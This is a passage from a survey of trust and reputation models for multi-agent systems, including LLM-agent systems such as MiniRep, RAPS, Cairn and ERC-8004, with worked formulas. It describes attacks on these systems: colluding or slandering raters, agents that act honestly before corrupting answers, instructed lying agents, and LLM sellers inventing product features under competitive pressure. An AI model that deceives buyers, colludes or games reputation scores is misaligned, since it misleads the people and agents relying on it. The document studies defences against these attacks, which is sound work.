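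3. It limits the influence of agents that run on the same underlying model. Three equal copies together get 1.11 times the weight of one.
4. It selects seven of the ten agents and takes a weighted vote.
5. It updates each agent's record. Recent quality falls faster after a bad answer than it rises after a good one, and an agent whose answer the system has flagged stays under suspicion for at least three tasks.

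A flagged answer has a risk of at least 0.9, which multiplies its weight by less than 0.001. A further penalty divides the result by 100, and even the best past record cannot offset the combined reduction.

Zhang and colleagues ran MiniRep on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks, with three malicious agents among the ten. They used seven attacks. In some, the attackers agreed on one wrong answer, with the same or different arguments for it. In two, they behaved honestly for 30 tasks first. In others, they changed a single arithmetic operation or boundary value in a good answer. With different mixtures of models and different choices of attackers, this made 112 attack conditions per benchmark. The seven rival methods included a plain majority vote and the beta score:

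| Benchmark | Best rival, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best rival, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 59.3% | 66.8% | 54.4% | 62.0% |
| Programming | 79.5% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Labelling emotions, exact match | 21.5% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 21.2% |
| Labelling emotions, partial credit | 36.4% | 34.4% | 34.9% | 33.9% |

The clear gain is in mathematics, where MiniRep beat every rival in 84 of the 112 conditions. But its lead is about 7.5 points with or without an attack, so most of it comes from picking good answers rather than resisting attackers. Under attack, MiniRep lost 4.8 points on average in mathematics and the beta score lost only 0.9, although the beta score started much lower.

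Zhang and colleagues report eight programming conditions for the two attacks that begin with honest behaviour, all with the same mixture of strong and weak models. MiniRep beat the best rival method in five, by at most three tasks in 100, and tied in two. The comparison favoured MiniRep, which used the small model's verdict before the vote, while the rival methods received it only afterwards. The agents did not debate, so the tests do not cover attackers that talk honest agents out of a correct answer.

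MiniRep updates its records from the small model's verdicts and the agreement between agents, without ever receiving the correct answers. Yu and Singh's truster and TRAVOS instead update theirs from the outcomes of interactions. MiniRep can therefore be used on tasks where nobody grades the answers, but an attacker can improve its own reputation by fooling the small model.

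## Combining an agent's own experience with the opinions of others

Once A has filtered or weighed the testimonies, it has two estimates of B: a score from its own dealings and a reputation from the witnesses. According to Yu, most trust models combine the two in a weighted average:

trust = g × own score + (1 − g) × reputation

Here g, between 0 and 1, is the weight A gives its own experience. A relies only on witnesses when g = 0 and only on its own experience when g = 1. TRAVOS doesn't use g. It adds the adjusted counts from each witness's report to A's own counts, so the weight of each side depends on how much evidence it has.

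### A fixed share

Many models fix g in advance, usually at 0.5. In the running example, A's own score for B is 0.75 and the five unfiltered reports give 0.5, so A's trust in B is 0.63. If A had 200 dealings with B and three quarters of them had gone well, the result would be almost the same, although A would have little to learn from witnesses. If A had never dealt with B, half of its trust would come from the score of 1/2 that the beta formula gives any stranger.

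Yu cites experiments by Barber and Kim (2003), which did not include false testimony. Other agents' reports gave the truster an accurate picture sooner, but its own experience was more useful in the long run. A fixed weight g on the truster's own experience is therefore likely to be too high at first and too low later. Fullam and Barber (2007) let the truster learn which of several values of g has worked best so far, but an expert has to supply those values.

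### Raising the share as the record grows

Mui and Mohtashemi (2002) start with g = 0 and raise it with N, the number of A's own dealings with B:

g = N / N_min while N is below N_min, and g = 1 afterwards

Zhang and Cohen shift weight from the public score to the private one in the same way, and N_min comes from the same formula, known as the Chernoff bound. Here it limits the error in A's own estimate of B's reliability. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence,

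N_min = −ln((1 − 0.95)/2) / (2 × 0.1²) = 184.4

A therefore needs 185 dealings. It has had two, so its g is about 0.01 and its trust in B is 0.50, almost exactly the value the witnesses report.

The bound is cautious because it has to hold however reliable the provider is. For a provider that succeeds 80% of the time, about 60 dealings would give the same precision. Suppose A has had 100 dealings with such a provider, so its own estimate is accurate to within about 0.08. The rule still gives the witnesses 46% of the weight, and if only W4 and W5 answer, A's trust falls to 0.47.

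The rule also doesn't depend on how much the witnesses know. In the running example, one witness with one dealing would get the same 99% share as five witnesses with fifty dealings.

Yu points out that the rule assumes stable behaviour, because g never decreases. Suppose B succeeds in 90% of its first 185 dealings with A and in only 20% after that. A no longer uses witnesses after the first 185, and with a plain beta score it would take almost 250 more dealings for B's score to fall below 0.5. A forgetting factor would speed this up, but it conflicts with the rule. With λ = 0.9, A remembers at most ten dealings, so if it counts only those, g never exceeds about 0.05.

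### Four sources in one score

FIRE combines four sources: A's own dealings, rules about roles, witnesses found through referrals, and certified references that B supplies. Under a role rule, A might expect an agent with the same owner to be completely honest, or an ordinary seller to deliver slightly less than it promises. A's owner writes these rules and sets how strongly A should believe each one.

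Ratings run from −1 to +1. For each source, Huynh and colleagues take a weighted mean of the ratings, in which a rating loses half its weight every five rounds. (Role rules have their strength of belief as their weight instead.) They then work out how reliable that mean is. With their default settings, the formula comes to

reliability = (1 − 2^(−S)) × (1 − D/2)

where S is the sum of the ratings' weights and D is their average distance from the mean. One fresh rating gives a reliability of 0.5, and two that agree give 0.75. Finally, FIRE multiplies each source's reliability by a fixed coefficient to get its weight in the overall average. The coefficients are 2 for own dealings and role rules, 1 for witnesses, and 0.5 for references, since B will show only its best ones.

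Suppose all the dealings in the running example are recent, with +1 for a good one and −1 for a bad one. B also presents ten perfect references, and A has a weak rule that sellers like B are slightly disappointing:

| Source | Mean rating | Reliability | Coefficient | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own two dealings | +1 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Role rule (strength 0.3) | −0.2 | 0.19 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Five witnesses | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
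| References | +1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overall score is 0.67, which corresponds to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. A's two dealings have half of the total weight, three times as much as the fifty dealings that the witnesses report. Under the Chernoff rule, A's two dealings had 1% of the weight.

The witnesses have little weight here partly because they disagree. If all five were liars and reported only failures, their reliability would be 1 and their weight would double. The reliability term thus gives more weight to colluders, whose reports agree, than to honest witnesses to a provider whose work varies.

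Huynh and colleagues compared FIRE with SPORAS, a system by Zacharia and Maes that collects every customer's ratings in one place. They used the same simulated market as in their test of certified references. SPORAS was slightly ahead on the first dealing, with an average gain of 0.20 against −0.16 for FIRE. By the tenth, customers using FIRE were gaining 5.53 on average, compared with 3.62 for those using SPORAS, and the gap stayed at about two points. FIRE also used far fewer ratings, an average of 3.3 per evaluation after ten rounds, compared with 15.6 for SPORAS.

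The advantage came from giving more weight to an agent's own dealings. In this market the service got worse with distance, so a customer near a provider could honestly recommend it to a distant customer, who would get worse service. SPORAS treated both customers' ratings alike. Such differences in service may also help explain why Barber and Kim found that an agent's own experience worked better in the long run, even when nobody lied.

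FIRE also performed better when conditions changed. When providers had a 2% chance per round of switching to a completely different level of performance, customers using FIRE still gained about 4 per dealing. In another test, where agents also joined, left and moved, customers using FIRE gained between 4 and 5, while those using SPORAS did no better than customers that chose at random. None of these tests included role rules, and all reports were again honest.

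The credibility scores that Huynh later added to FIRE depend on how much a reporter's ratings differed from what the truster then experienced. When fewer than half of the reporters were inaccurate, witnesses and references remained about as useful as in an honest market. When every referee gave extremely distorted references, the truster stopped using references and did worse than one using SPORAS.

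FIRE's fixed coefficients are another weakness. Its reliability terms depend on the number and spread of the ratings, but not on whether a source has been right in the past. If more witnesses start to lie, the witness coefficient stays at 1, so Huynh proposes adjusting each coefficient according to how accurate its source has been.

### Learning the balance from outcomes

ACT, a model by Yu, learns both g and the weight of each witness from how A's dealings turn out. It uses actor-critic learning, a form of trial-and-error learning in which the actor makes the choices and the critic adjusts the actor by comparing each result with the recent average.

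Reinforcement learning often describes the world as a set of states, but ACT does without them. For each provider, A stores only its own record, a number p for each witness, a similar number for each of the two sources of evidence, and running averages of past rewards. A dealing then goes as follows:

1. A consults the M witnesses with the highest weights, and sometimes tries unknown ones. It always explores at first, and later does so 10% of the time.
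2. It averages their testimonies by weight to get B's reputation, and combines this with its own score using g. It does the same for the other candidates and hires the provider with the highest result.
3. It receives a reward r, which is 4 if the dealing succeeds and −1 if it fails.
4. It updates the witnesses' numbers and turns them into weights that add up to 1: weight_k = exp(p_k) / Σ exp(p_l).
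5. It updates g.

The update for witness k is

new p_k = p_k + 0.4 × (r − average past reward − 0.05 × θ_k) × (1 − weight_k)

where θ_k is the share of the witness's testimonies about B that recommended B before a dealing that failed. This term is there to penalise false praise, which Yu considers the most common form of collusion.

Yu applies the update to the witnesses "whose testimonies resulted in the selection" of B. Suppose all five witnesses start with equal weights and the average past reward is zero. If the phrase covers only the witnesses that recommended B, one good dealing leaves the three honest witnesses with weights of 0.28 each and the two liars with 0.08 each, so B's reputation rises from 0.50 to 0.65. But if it covers every witness that A consulted, all five gain the same amount and the liars' share of the total weight stays the same. A failure would then reduce the honest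 witnesses' weights slightly more than those of the liars, W4 and W5, because θ penalises mistaken praise but not mistaken criticism.

To update g, A asks what each source would have advised on its own, taking a score of 0.5 or more as advice to hire. A source that was right gets a reward of 1, and one that was wrong gets −10. Each source has its own p, which changes in the same way as a witness's but without the θ term, and

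g = exp(p_own) / (exp(p_own) + exp(p_witnesses))

Suppose g is 0.5, the past averages are zero, and A's own record favours B while the witnesses narrowly advise against it. If A hires B and the dealing succeeds, g rises to 0.90. If it fails, g falls to 0.10, even if the failure was bad luck. When both sources give the same advice, g does not change. A also learns nothing about advice that leads it to avoid a provider, so successful bad-mouthing goes unpunished here as well.

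Yu tested ACT in a market of 100 providers. Only ten were honest, and even these failed in 10% of their dealings. The others started with failure rates of 40%, 60% or 80%, which then drifted. Up to 80% of the 100 witnesses were malicious. Half of the malicious ones shifted their testimonies by 0.1 to 0.4 and the rest by 0.8 to 1. Ten trusters used each method for 200 tasks apiece. Yu measured the loss of utility, which with these rewards equals the share of dealings that failed.

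The first tests covered only the choice of g, with witnesses that lied independently:

| Rival rule for g | How much lower the loss was with ACT's g |
|---|---|
| Always 0 (witnesses only) | 23.0% |
| Always 0.5 | 16.8% |
| Always 1 (own dealings only) | 32.0% |
| Chernoff rule | 16.7% |
| Fullam and Barber's learned choice | 15.4% |

The Chernoff rule did no better than a fixed weight of 0.5. It relies heavily on witnesses early on, when a truster has no dealings of its own to check them against, and many witnesses in this market lied.

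The next tests used the whole of ACT. In the tests with collusion, malicious witnesses praised the worst providers and told the truth about all the others, which built up their credibility. The rivals were a 2010 method by Weng and others that discards testimonies which contradict the truster's own view, Yu and Singh's falling weights, and a beta score that pools every report:

| Method | Failed dealings, no collusion | Failed dealings, collusion |
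|---|---|---|
| ACT | 9% | 18% |
| Weng and others | 13% | 25% |
| Yu and Singh | 29% | 41% |
| Pooling every report | 31% | 57% |

Without collusion, ACT's failure rate was about as low as the honest providers' own. Collusion doubled it, but ACT still did better than the other methods. ACT also gave colluding providers 78% less work than Weng's method did, and 86% less than Yu and Singh's. Yu explains the second gap by the fact that Yu and Singh's trusters stop asking witnesses once they have enough dealings of their own, so they are slow to notice when a provider changes. The colluders only praised their partners, which θ penalises. Yu did not test colluders that slander honest providers.

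Yu presents ACT as a way to avoid setting weights by hand, but it replaces the weight g with eight other settings, including the learning rate, the threshold for a recommendation and the penalty of −10. The sensitivity analysis varies only M, the number of witnesses. Raising M above about 15% of the witness population did not reduce the colluders' share of the work any further, while computing time kept growing.

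Dropping doubtful witnesses can make decisions worse, as a second application shows. Yu simulated a radio network in which a base station judges whether a frequency is free. It combines its own reading with reports from 100 devices, and gives its own reading more weight when it is more confident. Trust scores greatly reduced the losses when attackers lied most of the time. But when they lied only 40% of the time, a plain vote did slightly better. The trust model ignored any device with a score below 0.65, so it excluded devices that were right 60% of the time and would still have helped the vote.

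### Merging evidence among language-model agents

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, adapt a trust scheme from ad-hoc networks, where devices pass on each other's messages without a central controller. In their system, RAPS, each agent declares what kind of message it can handle, and a message goes to the agents whose declarations match it best. Before sending work to another agent, the sender checks that agent's reputation. A builds up B's reputation in four steps:

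1. When B produces a message, A's "watchdog", a language model, marks it as good or bad. A adds the mark to its own beta record of B and to a second, merged record, both with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
2. A may ask a few witnesses for their own beta records of B.
3. A measures how far each witness's score is from the merged one, in standard deviations. A gap above a set threshold counts against the witness's credibility.
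4. If the report passes this test, or A already considers the witness credible, A multiplies its counts by a discount ω, between 0 and 1, and adds them to the merged record. (As printed, the credibility condition is the wrong way round and would admit the witnesses that fail the test most often.)

This test allows for uncertainty, unlike one with a fixed distance cutoff. In the running example, W4 is 3.2 standard deviations from A's own score and W5 is 2.7, while the honest witnesses are all within 0.4. A threshold of 2 would remove only the two liars.

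Li and colleagues write that with this discount, testimony "can modulate but does not overwhelm" first-hand evidence. The formula does not guarantee this, because it discounts each witness separately and sets no limit on the total. The paper does not give a value for ω. With ω = 0.1 and no deviation test, the five reports would lower B's score from 0.75 to 0.60.

The problem grows if A asks the same witnesses after every message. Each time, A's own verdict adds one dealing to the merged record. A witness that remembers ten dealings also adds one, mostly from evidence that A has already counted. Five such witnesses would outweigh A's own observations by five to one. To give its own observations more weight than testimony, A would have to limit the witnesses' combined weight and count only what is new in each report.

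Li and colleagues tested RAPS on 153 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and told some of the agents to lie:

| Truthful and lying agents | RAPS | RAPS without reputation | Best rival system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 88.2% | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| 4 and 1 | 87.6% | 83.7% | 81.7% |
| 3 and 2 | 84.3% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 83.0% | 33.3% | 32.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 86.3% | 53.6% | 52.9% |

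When three of the five agents were liars, the reputation layer kept the team's score from collapsing. The team did about as well as one honest agent working alone, which scored 81.7% on the same test.

It is unclear how much the testimonies contributed to this, because the version without reputation also lacks first-hand ratings. The watchdog runs on the same model as the agents and judges each message immediately, so A may have had enough direct evidence to manage without witnesses. The liars' instructions concerned their answers, and the paper describes no attack in which they also falsify their ratings of other agents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system is vulnerable during the first exchanges, before the watchdogs have gathered enough evidence. Testimony could help most at that stage, but A would also have the least evidence of its own to check it against.

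## Shared rating platforms and rewards for honest rating

So far A has mostly asked its witnesses one by one. A shared platform instead collects everybody's ratings where any truster can read them. A no longer has to search for witnesses, and a witness can no longer praise B to one agent while slandering it to another. But a single false rating now reaches every truster. If the platform publishes only a combined score, A also can't apply what it has learned about particular witnesses.

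### EigenTrust

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where some users upload fake files. They published it in 2003 in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. It turns every agent's private record into one global score per agent:

1. Agent i subtracts its bad downloads from j from its good ones. Call the result s(i, j).
2. It replaces negative results with zero and divides by the total, so that its ratings add up to 1: c(i, j) = max(s(i, j), 0) / Σ max(s(i, k), 0), summed over every agent k.
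3. All agents start with equal global scores. Each agent then divides its own score among the others in proportion to its ratings, and an agent's new score is the sum of what it receives.
4. The agents repeat step 3 until the scores settle.

Step 2 stops a liar from gaining influence by reporting huge numbers, because each agent has only one unit of trust to give away.

Suppose three agents, X, Y and Z, rate each other. X has had three more good downloads than bad from Y and one more from Z, so it rates Y 0.75 and Z 0.25. Y has had two more good downloads than bad from each of the others, so it rates both 0.5. Z has had good downloads from X and mostly bad ones from Y, so it gives X a rating of 1 and Y a rating of 0.

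| Round | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Final | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

No agent computes its own score. A hash function that agents can't control assigns the calculation to several other agents, and a majority vote resolves any disagreement between them. In a simulated network of 1,000 agents, the scores stabilized in fewer than ten rounds.

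The final scores are shares of a fixed total, so they show only relative trust. X's 0.42 means that X is more trusted than Y, but all three agents could be excellent or all three mediocre. The scores also don't separate bad agents from unknown ones, because Z's bad downloads from Y count as zero, as if the two had never met. In the running example, the invented failures from W4 and W5 would therefore be ignored, but so would an honest warning.

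A global score also hides differences in how B treats different agents. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that an agent can average the global score with its own ratings to avoid a provider that serves it badly but serves everyone else well. A deeper problem is that the method gives more weight to the opinions of agents that supply good files, assuming they are also likely to rate honestly. The good courier that slanders its rivals would therefore have more influence over their scores.

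### What a clique can do

Suppose Y and Z start to rate only each other. X's score drops to zero after one round, and the other two pass all the trust back and forth between them. To prevent this, EigenTrust relies on a few pre-trusted agents, such as the network's designers, and gives them a fixed share a of the trust in every round:

new score of j = (1 − a) × Σ (score of i × c(i, j)) + a × p(j)

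Here p(j) is 1 divided by the number of pre-trusted agents if j is one of them, and 0 otherwise. If X is the only pre-trusted agent and a = 0.2, X gets 0.20, Y gets 0.42 and Z gets 0.38. The clique still holds four fifths of the trust because X has had good downloads from both members, so it keeps passing trust to them. If those downloads had been bad, X would trust neither member. EigenTrust would then return X's trust to the pre-trusted agents, here only X, and the clique's share would shrink by a fifth each round toward zero.

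In one simulation, a clique that uploaded only fake files made up 40% of the network. About 87% of downloads were fake without a reputation system, and about 10% were fake with EigenTrust. EigenTrust's result was about the same when the malicious agents did not collude, and Kamvar and colleagues attributed the remaining fake downloads mostly to occasional mistakes by honest agents. The clique did better when its members earned some trust outside it by uploading good files. When 20 of 73 agents colluded and each colluder uploaded good files half the time, 28% of downloads were fake.

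Colluders were even more effective when they divided the work. Some uploaded only good files and gave all their trust to partners that uploaded only fakes. For every 500 good files the group supplied, it got about 5,000 fake ones downloaded, twice as many as when each colluder did both jobs.

### Paying for reports

A platform also needs agents to file ratings, even though an honest report may help a witness's competitors find a good provider. A flat fee would bring in more reports, but a witness could collect it for a random answer. If the platform can't see how a transaction went, it can't pay for accuracy, but it can compare the report with another agent's.

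Jurca and Faltings's early scheme pays for a report only if it matches the next report on the same provider. This rewards honesty when a witness expects others to have had the same experience. But suppose 90% of providers are good and succeed four times in five, while the rest succeed once in five. A witness whose only dealing with a provider failed should still expect the next witness to report success with probability 0.62. If the platform pays equally for any match, the witness earns more on average by falsely reporting success.

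Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's peer prediction method of 2005 corrects for this. As *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains, it pays a witness according to how well its report predicts that of another witness chosen at random. In the example, a report of "good" predicts that the other witness will also say "good" with probability 0.78, and a report of "bad" lowers this to 0.62. The payment depends on the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what the other witness actually said. Adding 2 keeps the payments positive:

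| Witness's report | Payment if the other says "good" | Payment if the other says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 1.76 | 0.47 |
| "Bad" | 1.51 | 1.04 |

If the other witness is honest, the witness can expect a higher reward for telling the truth than for lying. After a failed transaction, it can expect 1.33 for the truth and 1.26 for a lie. After a successful one, it can expect 1.48 for the truth and 1.41 for a lie.

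However, if both witnesses agree to always say "good", each gets 1.76 every time, compared with an average of 1.44 for honest rating. Neither gains by breaking the agreement alone. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) makes the general point that truth-telling is one equilibrium among many, and that equilibria in which the reports carry no information can give rewards at least as high.

Honesty is also worth only about 0.07 per report here, so a small bribe would outweigh it. A platform can multiply all the payments, but this is expensive, so Jurca and Faltings looked for the smallest payments that still reward honesty. If every lie in the example must cost the witness at least 1 on average, and no payment can be negative, the cheapest scheme pays 3.57 when both witnesses say "good", 8.31 when both say "bad", and nothing when they disagree. An honest report then costs the platform 2.90 on average. But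 two witnesses that agree to call every provider "bad" get 8.31 each per report, nearly three times the honest average.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that carefully chosen payments can make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other. That gives witnesses with no stake in the result a reason to settle on honest reporting, but a competitor that wants to ruin B may accept the lower payment. The method also needs past ratings, which a new platform doesn't have, to work out how one report predicts another. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) describes this need for past ratings as a major problem.

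### Penalising sellers on the strength of complaints

A platform can also use noisy reports to make the trustees themselves more honest. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied language models that write product listings and invent features to win sales. When they told the models to list only features the product had, but put them under competitive pressure, fabrication rates were still 63% to 80%. The platform in their study can't check the claims and sees only the complaint rate D, which includes some mistaken complaints from satisfied buyers.

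Their mechanism, CARP, lowers a seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

The threshold τ is set slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints, so that an honest seller receives no penalty for them. The term λr makes the penalty harsher for sellers with high reputations, because buyers check their claims less carefully and so complain less often. The constant c sets the overall severity. With the study's values, τ = 0.075 and λ = 3.6, a complaint rate of 6% carries no penalty. A rate of 17.5% carries a penalty of 0.1c for a seller with a reputation of 0 and 0.46c for a seller with a reputation of 1. Reputation recovers a little each round, and sellers with higher reputations reach more buyers.

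Yang and colleagues built simulated markets from real catalogues with 3,350 brands and 793,678 products. In the main test, 30 sellers competed over five rounds, and they repeated this with 30 different draws of the market for each of four models. They counted both the buyers that a false claim had misled and the sales that honest sellers lost. On this combined measure, CARP did best with all four models. It was also the only active penalty that cost honest sellers nothing:

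| Penalty | Sales an honest seller keeps |
|---|---|
| CARP | 100% |
| Beta reputation | 96% |
| Flat penalty | 91% |
| CARP without the threshold | 89% |

The penalty limits the harm by sending fewer buyers to dishonest sellers, but by itself it hardly changed what the models wrote. Yang and colleagues therefore added a short note to a model's prompt after any round in which its reputation fell. When the note stayed in the prompt from then on, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points in the two closed ones. A neutral note added at the same times had almost no effect.

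They interpret the drop as self-interest because the note never mentions honesty. But the note instructs the seller to reverse its last change on the grounds that it hurt sales, and the lasting version adds an instruction not to bring the change back. The models may simply have followed these instructions, which the neutral note did not contain.

The simulated complaints come only from misled buyers and honest mistakes. In a real market, a seller's rivals could also file false complaints. If they pushed an honest seller's complaint rate above 7.5%, CARP would penalise that seller, most severely if its reputation was excellent. Yang and colleagues leave collusion between sellers to future work.

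### Cairn: a shared record of tools and services

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a working platform on which language-model agents rate data sources, software tools and other agents. An agent looks up a tool before using it and files a rating afterwards. Each rating has a score from 0 to 1 and a weight, which is 1 if the agent used the tool and 0.5 if it only inspected it. It can also include a written explanation, measurements and a list of what went wrong. A small judge model can write the ratings automatically for agents that run in the coding program Claude Code.

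Cairn keeps a beta record for each tool. Each rating adds ws to the good count and w(1 − s) to the bad one, and this evidence loses half its weight every three days. If μ is the beta score and n the evidence that remains, the published score is

score = C × μ + (1 − C) × 0.5, where C = n / (n + 3)

The beta score already pulls a tool with little evidence towards 0.5, and the confidence C pulls it closer still. One completely negative rating of a new tool therefore lowers its score only from 0.5 to 0.458. Ten perfect ratings on the same day raise it to 0.82, but without new ratings it falls to 0.72 after three days and 0.52 after twelve. This decay keeps the record up to date in a busy market but disadvantages tools that few agents use. A flawless tool that gets one rating a day can never score above 0.72. Cairn publishes C next to the score so an agent can tell a tool with little evidence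 from a mediocre one.

Chard and colleagues tested the formula in simulations, with 5 in place of 3 in the confidence term and 100 runs per setting:

- **Wrong answers.** Some agents always answered wrongly but rated others truthfully. Detection was perfect when agents chose partners at random (F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, was 1.00). It was nearly as good, at 0.94, when they favoured partners with high scores. When they used only partners above a minimum score and confidence, it collapsed to 0.07, because nobody used the bad agents often enough to produce evidence against them.
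- **Slander.** Some agents gave everyone else a score of 0. This did almost no damage while they were a minority, but as they approached half the population, the system came to flag nearly all the honest agents.
- **Collusion.** Members of a clique gave each other 1 and everyone else 0. With random choice of partners, the system detected them only while they were a minority.
- **Camouflage.** Some agents answered correctly at first and then always wrongly. The system caught 95% of them within the simulated period and the rest in longer runs.

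The method fails sharply near one half because its formula gives every rater the same credibility. Yu and Singh's falling weights or TRAVOS could reduce the influence of a lying majority, because they check each witness against the truster's own dealings. The camouflaged agents rated others truthfully throughout, so the simulations don't show what happens when a rater earns a good reputation and then lies. Chard and colleagues acknowledge that Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat.

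They also tested whether agents can find a suitable tool by describing a task. The live platform held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources. The tool an agent had used for the task appeared among the first five results 65% of the time. For tools with mostly negative ratings, this fell to 34%, so an agent that finds no warning should not conclude that a tool is safe.

In a field study, a judge model rated 14,966 comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' upvotes (0.03), while a second judge model largely agreed with the first (0.85). Popularity and judged quality clearly differ on Moltbook, but two models can make the same mistakes, and the study had no independent measure of which agents were reliable.

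### Keeping more than a score

Cairn combines all of an agent's ratings into one main score. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work that also records how strictly each result was checked. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, and ten security audits checked only by automated scanners. The other has completed only 50 debugging tasks, but human experts have checked its 30 security audits and found 85% of them successful. For a security audit of a contract that handles $10 million, their system would ignore the debugging records and prefer the second agent. The first might still get the job if it put down a larger deposit, which it would lose for poor work.

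In the framework, each record lists the agent, the task, the method of checking and its strength, the outcome, the time, and any later dispute. A policy engine would use the cards to assign work, grant access to data and decide how closely to check the results. Chishti and colleagues tested none of this, and they don't give a formula for the score or a way to measure the strength of a check. They note that agents could collude with their verifiers, and suggest assigning verifiers at random.

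The delegation framework by Tomašev and colleagues defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as the private threshold that a truster sets for a given task. It compares three ways of building a reputation:

- An unalterable ledger records how each task ended, what it cost and whether it met the deadline. Nobody can rewrite the history, but an agent can improve it by accepting only easy tasks.
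- In a web of trust, other agents issue signed credentials for particular skills. A truster that needs a legal translation can ask for an agent with that credential from an issuer it respects.
- Behavioural measures assess how an agent worked, including how clearly it explained its reasoning and whether it followed safety rules.

These proposals are also untested. The web of trust still leaves A with a trust problem, since A must now decide which issuers to believe. The behavioural measures need to be interpreted with care because, as Tomašev and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper, a model's written reasoning does not always match what happens inside it.

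### The ERC-8004 registry

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agents that find and hire each other through Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public databases that no single party controls. It defines one registry for identities, one for ratings and one for independent checks of an agent's work. The rating registry has changed a good deal between versions. In the first draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025, *ERC-8004*), the blockchain recorded only that an agent had allowed a client to rate it, and the client kept the rating in its own file.

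A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, records clients' ratings of agents on the blockchain as scores from 0 to 100. The registry can return the average score from all clients or only from those the truster selects. When an agent accepts a task, it signs a permission for the client to rate it. This keeps strangers from bad-mouthing the agent, but the agent can also give permission to its own false clients. The draft therefore warns of Sybil attacks and leaves it to others to build systems that judge the raters.

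The registry that has run since January 2026 is more open than this draft. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found that any account except those of the agent's owner and operators can rate it, without permission or proof of a dealing. The rating can be almost any number, with labels that the rater makes up. Under the label "review", some raters used a scale from 0 to 5 and others one from 0 to 100. Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

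| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged raters | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of filing a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

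They flagged raters whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since one company may fund accounts for many separate customers. However, the largest groups also rated long series of agents with the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

The plain average makes manipulation easy. To move an agent with n ratings from an average of m to a target T, an attacker needs one rating of (n + 1)T − nm. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to 0. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would rule this out, but an attacker could still raise the average to T with n(T − m)/(100 − T) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 would need four more to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues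 calculated that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one.

Few agents seem to use the registry to judge each other. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* counted 34,019 agents registered on Ethereum up to 9 June 2026, and 95% of them had no feedback from any client. Agents rarely rated each other, though they may evaluate each other in ways that leave no trace on the blockchain. The registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the three blockchains in May.

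Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales for each label, a median or trimmed average, a limit on the influence of any one source of funds, and proof that an interaction took place. They did not test these changes. Proof of payment would not be enough on its own, because an attacker who controls both the client and the agent can pay themselves and lose only the transaction fee.

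## Agents with no record, a new identity or changed behaviour

Most agents on Ethereum's registry have no feedback from clients. The beta score gives them all 1/2, so A cannot use it to choose between them. An agent with no record may also have just taken a new identity to get rid of a bad one. Even extensive feedback can be out of date, because the agent may have changed its behaviour since receiving it.

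### Judging a newcomer by its kind

Someone who needs a taxi in a strange city may pick a licensed one without knowing anything about the driver. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013), in *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, have software agents do much the same. Their agents learn stereotypes, which link the visible features of past partners to how those partners behaved, and apply them to partners they have never met. Taylor, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping Trust with Partial and Subjective Observability*, describe the learning step:

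1. A lists the providers it has dealt with, along with the features it could see and the beta score each provider earned.
2. It trains a model tree on this list. The tree splits the providers by the feature that best separates high scores from low ones, then splits each group again in the same way. Each branch ends in a small formula that predicts a score.
3. A runs a newcomer's features through the tree and uses the predicted score as the base rate in Jøsang and Haller's formula, where it counts as two imaginary dealings.

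A thus has a separate base rate for each kind of provider, instead of one for the whole market.

Suppose A has used six other providers. The three with insurance earned scores of 0.83, 0.83 and 0.80, and the three without earned 0.30, 0.33 and 0.40. If the tree splits on insurance and averages each group's scores, an insured newcomer starts at 0.82 and an uninsured one at 0.34. With two good dealings, B would score 0.91 if insured and 0.67 if not. After 40 good dealings out of 50, the two scores would be 0.80 and 0.78, so the stereotype matters mainly at the start.

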